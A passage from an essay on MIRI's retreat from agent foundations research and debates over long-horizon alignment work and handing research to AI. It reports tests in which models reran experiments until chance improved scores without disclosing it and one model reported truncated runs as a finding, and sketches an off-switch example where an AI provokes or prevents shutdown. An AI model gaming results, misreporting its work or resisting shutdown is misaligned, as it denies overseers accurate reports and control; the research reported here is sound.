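In 2021 and 2022 MIRI searched for better plans and supported both programmes on a smaller scale. By 2023 its leaders had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time. OpenAI's recently released language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, had impressed some of them more than they expected. The leaders had also found the public and policymakers more willing to take the risk of extinction seriously. MIRI said in *Announcing MIRI's new CEO and leadership team* (2023) that technical research was no longer its top priority.

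In a strategy update in early 2024, MIRI announced that its main aim was now an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Public communication would support that aim, and research came third. MIRI's leaders thought the effort was very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to than any other plan that they knew of. A dissenting note in the same update argued that research was what MIRI did best in the longer run, and recommended technical work that regulators could use, such as safety standards. *April 2024 Newsletter* (Stewart, 2024) reported that MIRI was enlarging its communications team and starting a research team on technical AI governance, which studies, for example, how governments could check that developers keep to an agreement.

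A few months later MIRI announced that its agent foundations team would leave at the end of June. Soares and Yudkowsky increasingly doubted that this kind of work would produce significant results in time. They had applied the same criterion to the 2017 directions. Before deciding to part with the team, MIRI considered giving it a different focus or hosting it as an independent group with its own funding.

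One commenter asked why an organisation that wanted a pause in AI development would not support the research that the pause was meant to allow. A MIRI employee replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research, but that its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it. The employee personally thought the work did more good than harm. Another commenter had drafted an open letter against the decision, but changed his mind after talking to the agent foundations team. He concluded that they would be better off raising their own money and setting their own agendas than working for leaders who had lost hope in the research.

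Leaving was still hard for Abram Demski, one of the team's researchers. He wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that making the decision and then applying for grants and jobs had taken up much of his research time that year. He had been out of work for over a month and was asking for donations online. Several people, some at MIRI, had advised him to continue with roughly the same research.

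He did, and two years later much of the team reunited at Resolution, a non-profit founded in June 2026 that is trying to automate parts of alignment research. Demski, Scott Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat all joined. Gillen, who is also a member of the new team, says in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that the group will continue in the spirit of the MIRI team. He largely agrees with MIRI about the deadline. He thinks the work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and he generally gives higher priority to efforts to delay it. He still sees value in adding to the knowledge that alignment will need.

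MIRI itself has kept its focus on policy and communication. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller about the danger of superintelligence, and MIRI's governance team drafted an international agreement. MIRI spent about 7.1 million dollars that year, close to what it spent when research was its priority, and continued a small amount of technical alignment work. *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) introduced a channel for AI news and analysis and reported six new papers on technical governance. In October 2026 MIRI updated a memo on China's willingness to discuss AI governance.

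### Was it a good bet?

Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, had doubts about agent foundations well before MIRI's leaders did. In 2017 the head of its technical AI safety work assessed the core of the agenda, which sought a complete and principled description of how an AI system should reason and decide. He estimated about a 20% chance that a mature version would significantly help researchers build aligned AI if they did little other alignment research. He knew of no case in which such a complete formal description had helped anyone design or repair a real AI system. The agenda also had few strong supporters among AI researchers, and outside academics and the funder's own advisers had reviewed five of MIRI's papers, mostly unfavourably. He then lowered his estimate to about 10%, because training AI to reason from human examples looked more promising and might leave little for the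 theory to add.

He still wanted Open Philanthropy to support some of the work, because hardly anyone else was likely to fund it and he respected the MIRI researchers who were more optimistic than he was. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $4.38 million in 2020. His estimate concerned agent foundations, so the failure of the 2017 directions doesn't test it directly. But he had warned that the theory would probably fit badly if early advanced AI resembled the machine learning of the time, and the most capable systems since then have been neural networks trained by gradient descent. That also counts against a programme built on finding an alternative to that approach.

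Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, is Resolution's only funder so far. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) reported the grant in July. The grant funds a range of theoretical and experimental work, all of which Resolution says could fail, so it does not show that the funder has changed its mind about agent foundations.

A MIRI employee, speaking personally in a discussion of its 2025 fundraiser, called the agent foundations team a clear success. The same employee thought "the research push of 2020/2021" had been "absolutely the right bet", although it produced essentially nothing. This most likely refers to the 2017 directions, which MIRI was still working on for most of 2020. They fit the employee's description of an ambitious project in which many people pursued a speculative idea. The dates don't fully match, because MIRI gave up its main push in December 2020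 and describes no comparable research effort in 2021. The remark doesn't refer to the agent foundations team, which the employee listed separately.

A good bet can still lose, so to judge this one, outsiders would need to know what chance of success MIRI gave it and why. MIRI has published little about either. The employee also said that MIRI's estimates of whether its projects will work have been fairly accurate, but the forecasts that outsiders can check, from 2018 and 2019, were too optimistic.

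A researcher whom MIRI once supported complained that its retreat had done wider damage, because many people took it to mean that all work of this kind was doomed. The researcher also accused MIRI of being insular, badly organised and not interested enough in earlier research. If that is right, the failure is partly due to the first of Soares's three causes, and a better-run group might do better.

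The complaint about wider damage is partly fair. MIRI's leaders knew the research well and badly wanted it to succeed, so others can reasonably take their loss of hope as evidence against similar work. In one online exchange, a commenter argued that people should. Another agreed that the work MIRI had funded would probably yield little, but didn't think this applied to all work on agent foundations. MIRI mainly judged that its research was too slow for the time it expected to have. Someone who expects more time, or has a different approach, can accept that judgement and still continue.

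Outsiders can also read the agent foundations papers and decide for themselves. For the 2017 programme, they know the aims, the dates and the verdict, but not which ideas MIRI tried or where each one got stuck, so they cannot tell whether a new proposal for replacing gradient descent repeats a mistake MIRI already made.

The secrecy may have contributed to the failure. Soares had expected it to speed up the research, but Demski came to believe that it slowed research down significantly, because secret work gets less feedback. He was also never sure what would have happened if MIRI had found something good enough to matter. The slow progress is consistent with Demski's view, but it could also have happened simply because the problem was very hard.

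## The case for long bets, and the replies

MIRI's leaders lost hope in agent foundations after about ten years, but other researchers may leave a hard problem within months. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thinks such departures are distorting the whole field, even though each one is reasonable.

### How a field can drift away from its hard problems

In Wentworth's example, Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows when people cannot check the answer. Bob spends the same months on debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. Alice learns why her problem is hard, correctly sees that she is making no progress on it, and moves to technical governance. Bob gets some small but tangible results, feels he is making progress, and stays.

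Wentworth worries about who remains after Alice leaves, though he doesn't say that she should have stayed. Bob has results to show funders and projects to offer newcomers, so the next researchers are likely to learn the field from him.

An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose ten people enter the field each year, five to work on a hard problem that matters and five on an easier one that doesn't. Every year 40% of the people on the hard problem see no way forward and leave, compared with 10% of those on the easier one. The field settles at 12 or 13 people on the hard problem and 50 on the easier one, even though newcomers split evenly. Now suppose newcomers start to split in the same proportions as the people already there, who hire and teach them. Five years later, about 3 people work on the hard problem and 66 on the easier one, though nobody has made a foolish choice.

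Wentworth proposes recruiting people who are less likely to get stuck. He argues that researchers usually find a way into a hard problem by noticing that it resembles something they already know and borrowing the tools. He therefore wants people who know a lot of applied mathematics, such as physicists a few years past their doctorates. In the first version of the example, cutting yearly departures from 40% to 20% would double the number of people on the hard problem. One commenter was highly sceptical that recruiting physicists would be productive. A physics doctoral student who wanted to help said the only opening they could see was a training programme, which they feared would lead straight to the easy problems.

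Another commenter thought that Alice had given up too early. The standard objections to work on latent knowledge describe worst cases, and they don't rule out a combination of imperfect methods that works well enough. Steinhardt's advice to wait for a solid argument before ruling out an approach supports this view. But if Alice was making no progress, the field lost little when she left, and she may do more good in governance. The field could still lose her understanding of why the problem is hard, because she has little reason to write it up, though it would be valuable to the next person.

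Another objection is that Bob may be doing the right work. One commenter recalled the language and vision researchers who insisted for years that neural networks learned only surface patterns, so making them larger brought nobody closer to real intelligence. That view now looks wrong, but many academics disliked GPT-2 when it appeared, and hardly anyone noticed the paper that described how language models improve with scale.

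Wentworth accepts that most work in any field is poor, but he complains that in alignment the poor work also spreads best. He asks whether a result would still matter once the rest of the problem was solved, since solving it will change several other things in ways nobody can predict. He thinks most work on controlling the behaviour of current models fails this test, but he largely exempts interpretability. He said interpretability would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as much time as it seems to have.

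The history of neural networks supports Wentworth's view that popularity is a bad guide to importance. But experts who were sure they could tell deep work from shallow were wrong about the most important method of their time, which should make anyone hesitate to sort Alice's and Bob's problems so confidently.

Theorists also have trouble telling when they have gone wrong. Connor Leahy, who works on AI safety, has argued that people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning unless they regularly check them against reality. Some theory allows such checks. Wentworth studies "natural abstractions", the idea that the world's structure leads very different minds to form the same concepts, and researchers can check this by comparing the concepts inside today's networks. One critic thought the mathematics might well be right, but that advanced AI was very unlikely to rely on these shared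 concepts as heavily as an alignment method would need. A theory can therefore pass every test available now and still fail when applied to aligning advanced AI.

Funders face a similar difficulty. If good work shows no visible results for years, they can't easily distinguish it from bad work, and a researcher who asks for patience has little to show them. The commenter who raised this problem had no solution.

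### Patience with a question, impatience with answers

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* draws on about a decade of his own attempts. He tells researchers to dwell in the fundamental questions "for however long it takes". He also tells them to doubt their own ideas quickly, and thoroughly enough to find the basic reason each one cannot work.

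His main exercise is a game in which a builder proposes a design for safe AI and a breaker looks for the flaw. A researcher should break five proposals, do other things for a while, then invent one or two more and break those too. He suggests doing this five or ten times as often as one otherwise would. Beginners should mostly attack complete designs, because someone who studies a single component can move the real difficulty to another component without noticing.

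A researcher can persist with a problem while quickly dropping her proposed solutions to it. Suppose she wants to build an AI system that lets people switch it off. She might first reward the system for being off. If the reward is large, the system has a reason to provoke people into pressing the switch, and if it is small, the system has a reason to stop them. She could then try to make the system exactly indifferent between being on and being off, but an indifferent system has no reason to keep the switch in working order. She may need only an afternoon to find the flaw in each design. Together, the flaws suggest that adjusting the reward for being off will never be enough, and whether that is true is a better question than the one she started with.

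Benson-Tilsen wants researchers to draw broad conclusions of this sort, for example that no proposal can work without a certain feature, and then to attack the conclusion as hard as they attacked the proposals. Like Steinhardt, he looks for an explanation that covers many failures, and he treats it as a guess to test.

Google DeepMind's two-week limit also doesn't require dropping the problem, but that team picks problems on which it can measure success. Benson-Tilsen gives no point at which to abandon a fundamental question, so he doesn't help someone in the eighth year without an answer decide whether to continue for a ninth. He does give people permission to leave. This research brings less funding, mentorship and company than other work, and he would much rather people openly decline to accept those drawbacks than take a neighbouring job and persuade themselves that it addresses the hard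 part, so Alice behaved well by his standard.

He is not optimistic about the research either. He compares alignment to reaching the moon with the technology of ancient Greece. In this analogy, most current alignment work is like drawing better sketches of the moon by eye, and some interpretability is like learning to grind stone, which might lead to lenses much later. He likens most agent foundations work to "mathematicians screwing around", which he considers healthy for a field to include and which would lead to calculus, but only after a very long time. He suspects that some other way of working could solve alignment within 50 years, but says that neither he nor anyone he knows of has found it. He calls his view a guess about method and isn't sure that agent foundations researchers would disagree with it.

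One of the firmest advocates of depth expects most of this work to come too late if the deadline is near, much as MIRI's leaders came to expect. He concludes that stopping the development of more capable AI matters more than alignment research and that enhancing human intelligence is a better investment.

People who defend long, unproductive stretches often cite Darwin and Einstein, who went years without publishable results on their main questions. Like the story of neural networks, these cases are weak evidence of how often such persistence succeeds. Both men were also less isolated than the comparison implies. Darwin sent at least 7,591 letters in his lifetime and Einstein more than 14,500, and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann helped Einstein with general relativity. A researcher can publish nothing for five years and still have colleagues who find mistakes every week.

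### One part of a portfolio

David Manheim, who works on AI policy and mathematical approaches to safety, defends foundational work with an argument about how the field should divide its effort. He does not claim that the work is likely to produce useful results soon.

He points out that many safety researchers in machine learning are investigating problems that theorists identified years earlier, so theory can be useful before anyone completes it. Timelines are also uncertain. If they are very short, every approach is less likely to work, and if they are long, theory has time to mature. Aligning the first human-level systems also would not settle what to do about far more capable ones. He thinks policy and close human supervision might be enough for a decade or two, but the field would then need the theory it had neglected.

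The obvious objection to long bets is that the money and people could do more elsewhere. In 2023, Manheim didn't think safety work on language models was so short of money that this mattered much, and he doubted that the mathematicians would be equally good at machine learning. Research on changing fields supports that doubt, at least for big moves. Mathematics is also cheap because it needs few computers.

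Manheim adds that this research is among the least likely to help anyone build more powerful AI. A commenter who broadly agreed with him was less sure of this, because thinking about agents had often led them close to ideas that might improve AI systems. They had kept several of these ideas private for over a year. Work on the limits of planning, for instance, can be hard to tell apart from work that leads to better planners.

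A portfolio argument is about how much effort a field should put into a direction, not whether a particular person should continue with it. According to a comment on *The Shortest Path Between Scylla and Charybdis*, a researcher with no strong preferences should look for directions that get less effort than they would in a good overall distribution. Even a direction with very few people has too many if the right number is zero. Researchers with strong preferences should give those some weight too, because people often work much better on what they care about.

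### Leaving the work for AI to finish

Vladimir Nesov (2025) argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that short timelines, the usual reason for dropping slow research, are a weaker reason than they seem, because people may not have to finish the work themselves. Once AI systems can do alignment research, people will have to tell them what to work on. Even a hopelessly incomplete agenda can guide them, and without one, people must rely more on the AI's own judgement about what is worth doing. The better people understand a line of research, the better they can direct it. Nesov thinks this applies especially to agent foundations and decision theory, while interpretability may well be useful soon anyway.

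His argument applies even if timelines are short, as long as there is a period when AI systems can advance the theory and people can still direct them and trust what they produce. Several commenters doubted that such a period would come, or that safety research done by AI could keep up with work on making AI more capable.

Charbel-Raphaël, one of the critics who replied, accepted that a half-finished paper is probably better than nothing, but estimated that short timelines make long-horizon research about ten times less useful. Theory takes time away from work on current systems or policy, and a mistaken agenda could mislead the AI researchers. He also warned of motivated reasoning, since people who have spent years on theory will naturally welcome an argument that it keeps its value.

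The warning is a good reason to check the argument carefully, but it doesn't show where the argument fails. The factor of ten is a guess, and even a tenth of the value can matter. If the deadline has a 20% chance of arriving each year, bet A (15 years, 40% chance of working) has a 1.4% chance of succeeding in time, and bet B (3 years, 10%) has a 5.1% chance. If unfinished work on a bet that would have succeeded keeps a tenth of its full value when the deadline arrives, counting that value raises A's score to 5.3% and B's to 5.6%. If it keeps only a fiftieth, A scores 2.2% and B 5.2%. Both calculations overstate A's value, because they give it the same credit whether the deadline arrives after one year or fourteen. The choice between the bets depends heavily on how much value unfinished work keeps, which nobody has measured.

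Someone must also choose to spend computing power on the agenda. Nikola Jurkovic expects that the leaders of AI companies, or AI systems they defer to, will make that choice. If they don't respect a line of research, nobody will continue it and the earlier work will probably have been wasted. He therefore advises researchers to build credibility and a widely accepted account of how their work would help, to put themselves in a position to supervise AI researchers, and to postpone engineering-heavy projects until engineering takes little effort.

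Wentworth replied that company leaders will matter much less than this. He argued that no company keeps a large lead for long, and that as long as one of them sells access to a model near the frontier, outsiders can use it for whatever they like, so researchers should learn to use AI well instead of trying to persuade executives. Two other commenters thought he was relying too much on present conditions. Lucas Teixeira expected companies to keep more computing power for their own research once AI could automate it. Thane Ruthenis thought they might stop selling their best models, because the models had become too dangerous or because using them in-house was more profitable. If progress speeds up, a model three months behind the best could also be far weaker.

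So far, outsiders have been able to use very strong models. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested two of them on research tasks for Epoch AI, an independent group that studies AI progress. The tests took thousands of dollars' worth of computing, which many small organisations could afford, but a large automated research programme would cost far more.

Others would postpone slow theoretical work until governments had secured a pause in AI development, because only then would researchers know they had enough time for it. In one exchange, the person who suggested this thought the most tempting reason to start earlier was that people who know agent foundations could better oversee AI systems working on it. How much that expertise would help depends on how soon the overseers can no longer follow the AI's ideas, which neither side claimed to know. Another drawback of waiting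 is that if everyone who understands the subject has moved on by the time a pause begins, the field will spend the first part of the pause training replacements.

AI systems in late 2026 can already prove major open theorems, which is enough to test part of the premise. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and has helped solve long-standing open problems. A theorist who can state a conjecture precisely may soon be able to leave the proof to a machine, but in agent foundations much of the difficulty is in finding the right thing to state.

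AI does worse at that kind of work. Owen and Bye asked two models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to invent a training technique, and compared the results with a recent human technique that neither had seen. Each model had 3,000 hours on a graphics processor. The better model's technique achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, after adjusting for how much it slowed training and excluding gains from luck. Both models had repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups contained little or no mention of this. Newer models that had probably been trained on the human paper still failed to match its result, so the difficulty was in carrying out ideas as well as in coming up with them. Owen and Bye also call recent progress exceptionally fast.

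Other tests by Epoch had similar results. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met Epoch's standard for its employees. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round, in which the models proposed promising research directions but struggled to turn them into usable experiments. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot study with a text limit too low for the models under test to finish, so 22% of the runs gave no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a finding about those models.

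These tests covered machine learning and office research, and results may differ for theory. To the extent that they carry over, they support the part of Nesov's argument about direction, because AI does best when a person has already set out a clear task. They also suggest that a vague agenda makes a poor instruction, since an AI system given one may return a plausible paper with a hidden flaw that a person must then find. Researchers who expect to hand their work over should therefore leave precise open questions, a record of what failed and why, and some way to recognise a right answer. MIRI's unpublished work from 2017 onwards gives an outside successor almost none of this. Resolution, where much of MIRI's old theory team now works, may show how much can be handed over.

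### Patient funding in other sciences

The best-known evidence for patience comes from biomedical research. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared scientists supported by two American funders. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) tolerated early failure, rewarded long-term success and let its investigators change course. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) gave grants with shorter review cycles, goals fixed in advance and little tolerance of failure at renewal.

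HHMI chooses scientists who are already doing very well, so a plain comparison would mostly measure how well it chooses. Azoulay and colleagues therefore compared 73 HHMI investigators with several hundred NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They gave more weight to those who most resembled the HHMI group, and looked at how each person's output changed over time. HHMI funding was associated with 39% more papers overall and 96% more papers in the most-cited 1%. The investigators also moved into newer topics. They failed more often too, as one would expect if they were taking bigger risks. They published 35% more papers that drew fewer citations than their least-cited work from before their appointment.

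The study doesn't isolate the effect of patience. HHMI investigators also had more funding, freedom and prestige, and the institute may have seen promise in them that didn't show in their publication records. They were also elite scientists in a field where failed experiments are usually recognisable, so a funder could still learn something by waiting.

A funder can also make a long commitment while most projects are dropped very quickly. Zhuo (2022), in *Exploit or Explore?*, studied laboratories that worked out the shapes of proteins under an NIH programme that ran for about 16 years and cost 1.3 billion dollars. About 98% of their experimental trials failed. Of their 335,553 projects, 71% got only one trial and fewer than 4% got more than ten. Zhuo modelled how the four largest laboratories chose what to try next, then simulated their work without the trials used only to learn whether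 a protein was promising. In the simulation, they published 51% fewer structures and received 57% fewer citations.

Those figures depend on the model, although it reproduced the laboratories' real output to within 10%. The laboratories combined long funding with quick tests, much as Benson-Tilsen advises for fundamental questions. But they could see at each stage whether a trial had failed, and they used hundreds of thousands of earlier results to predict which protein to try next. Funders of agent foundations have no comparable record to learn from.
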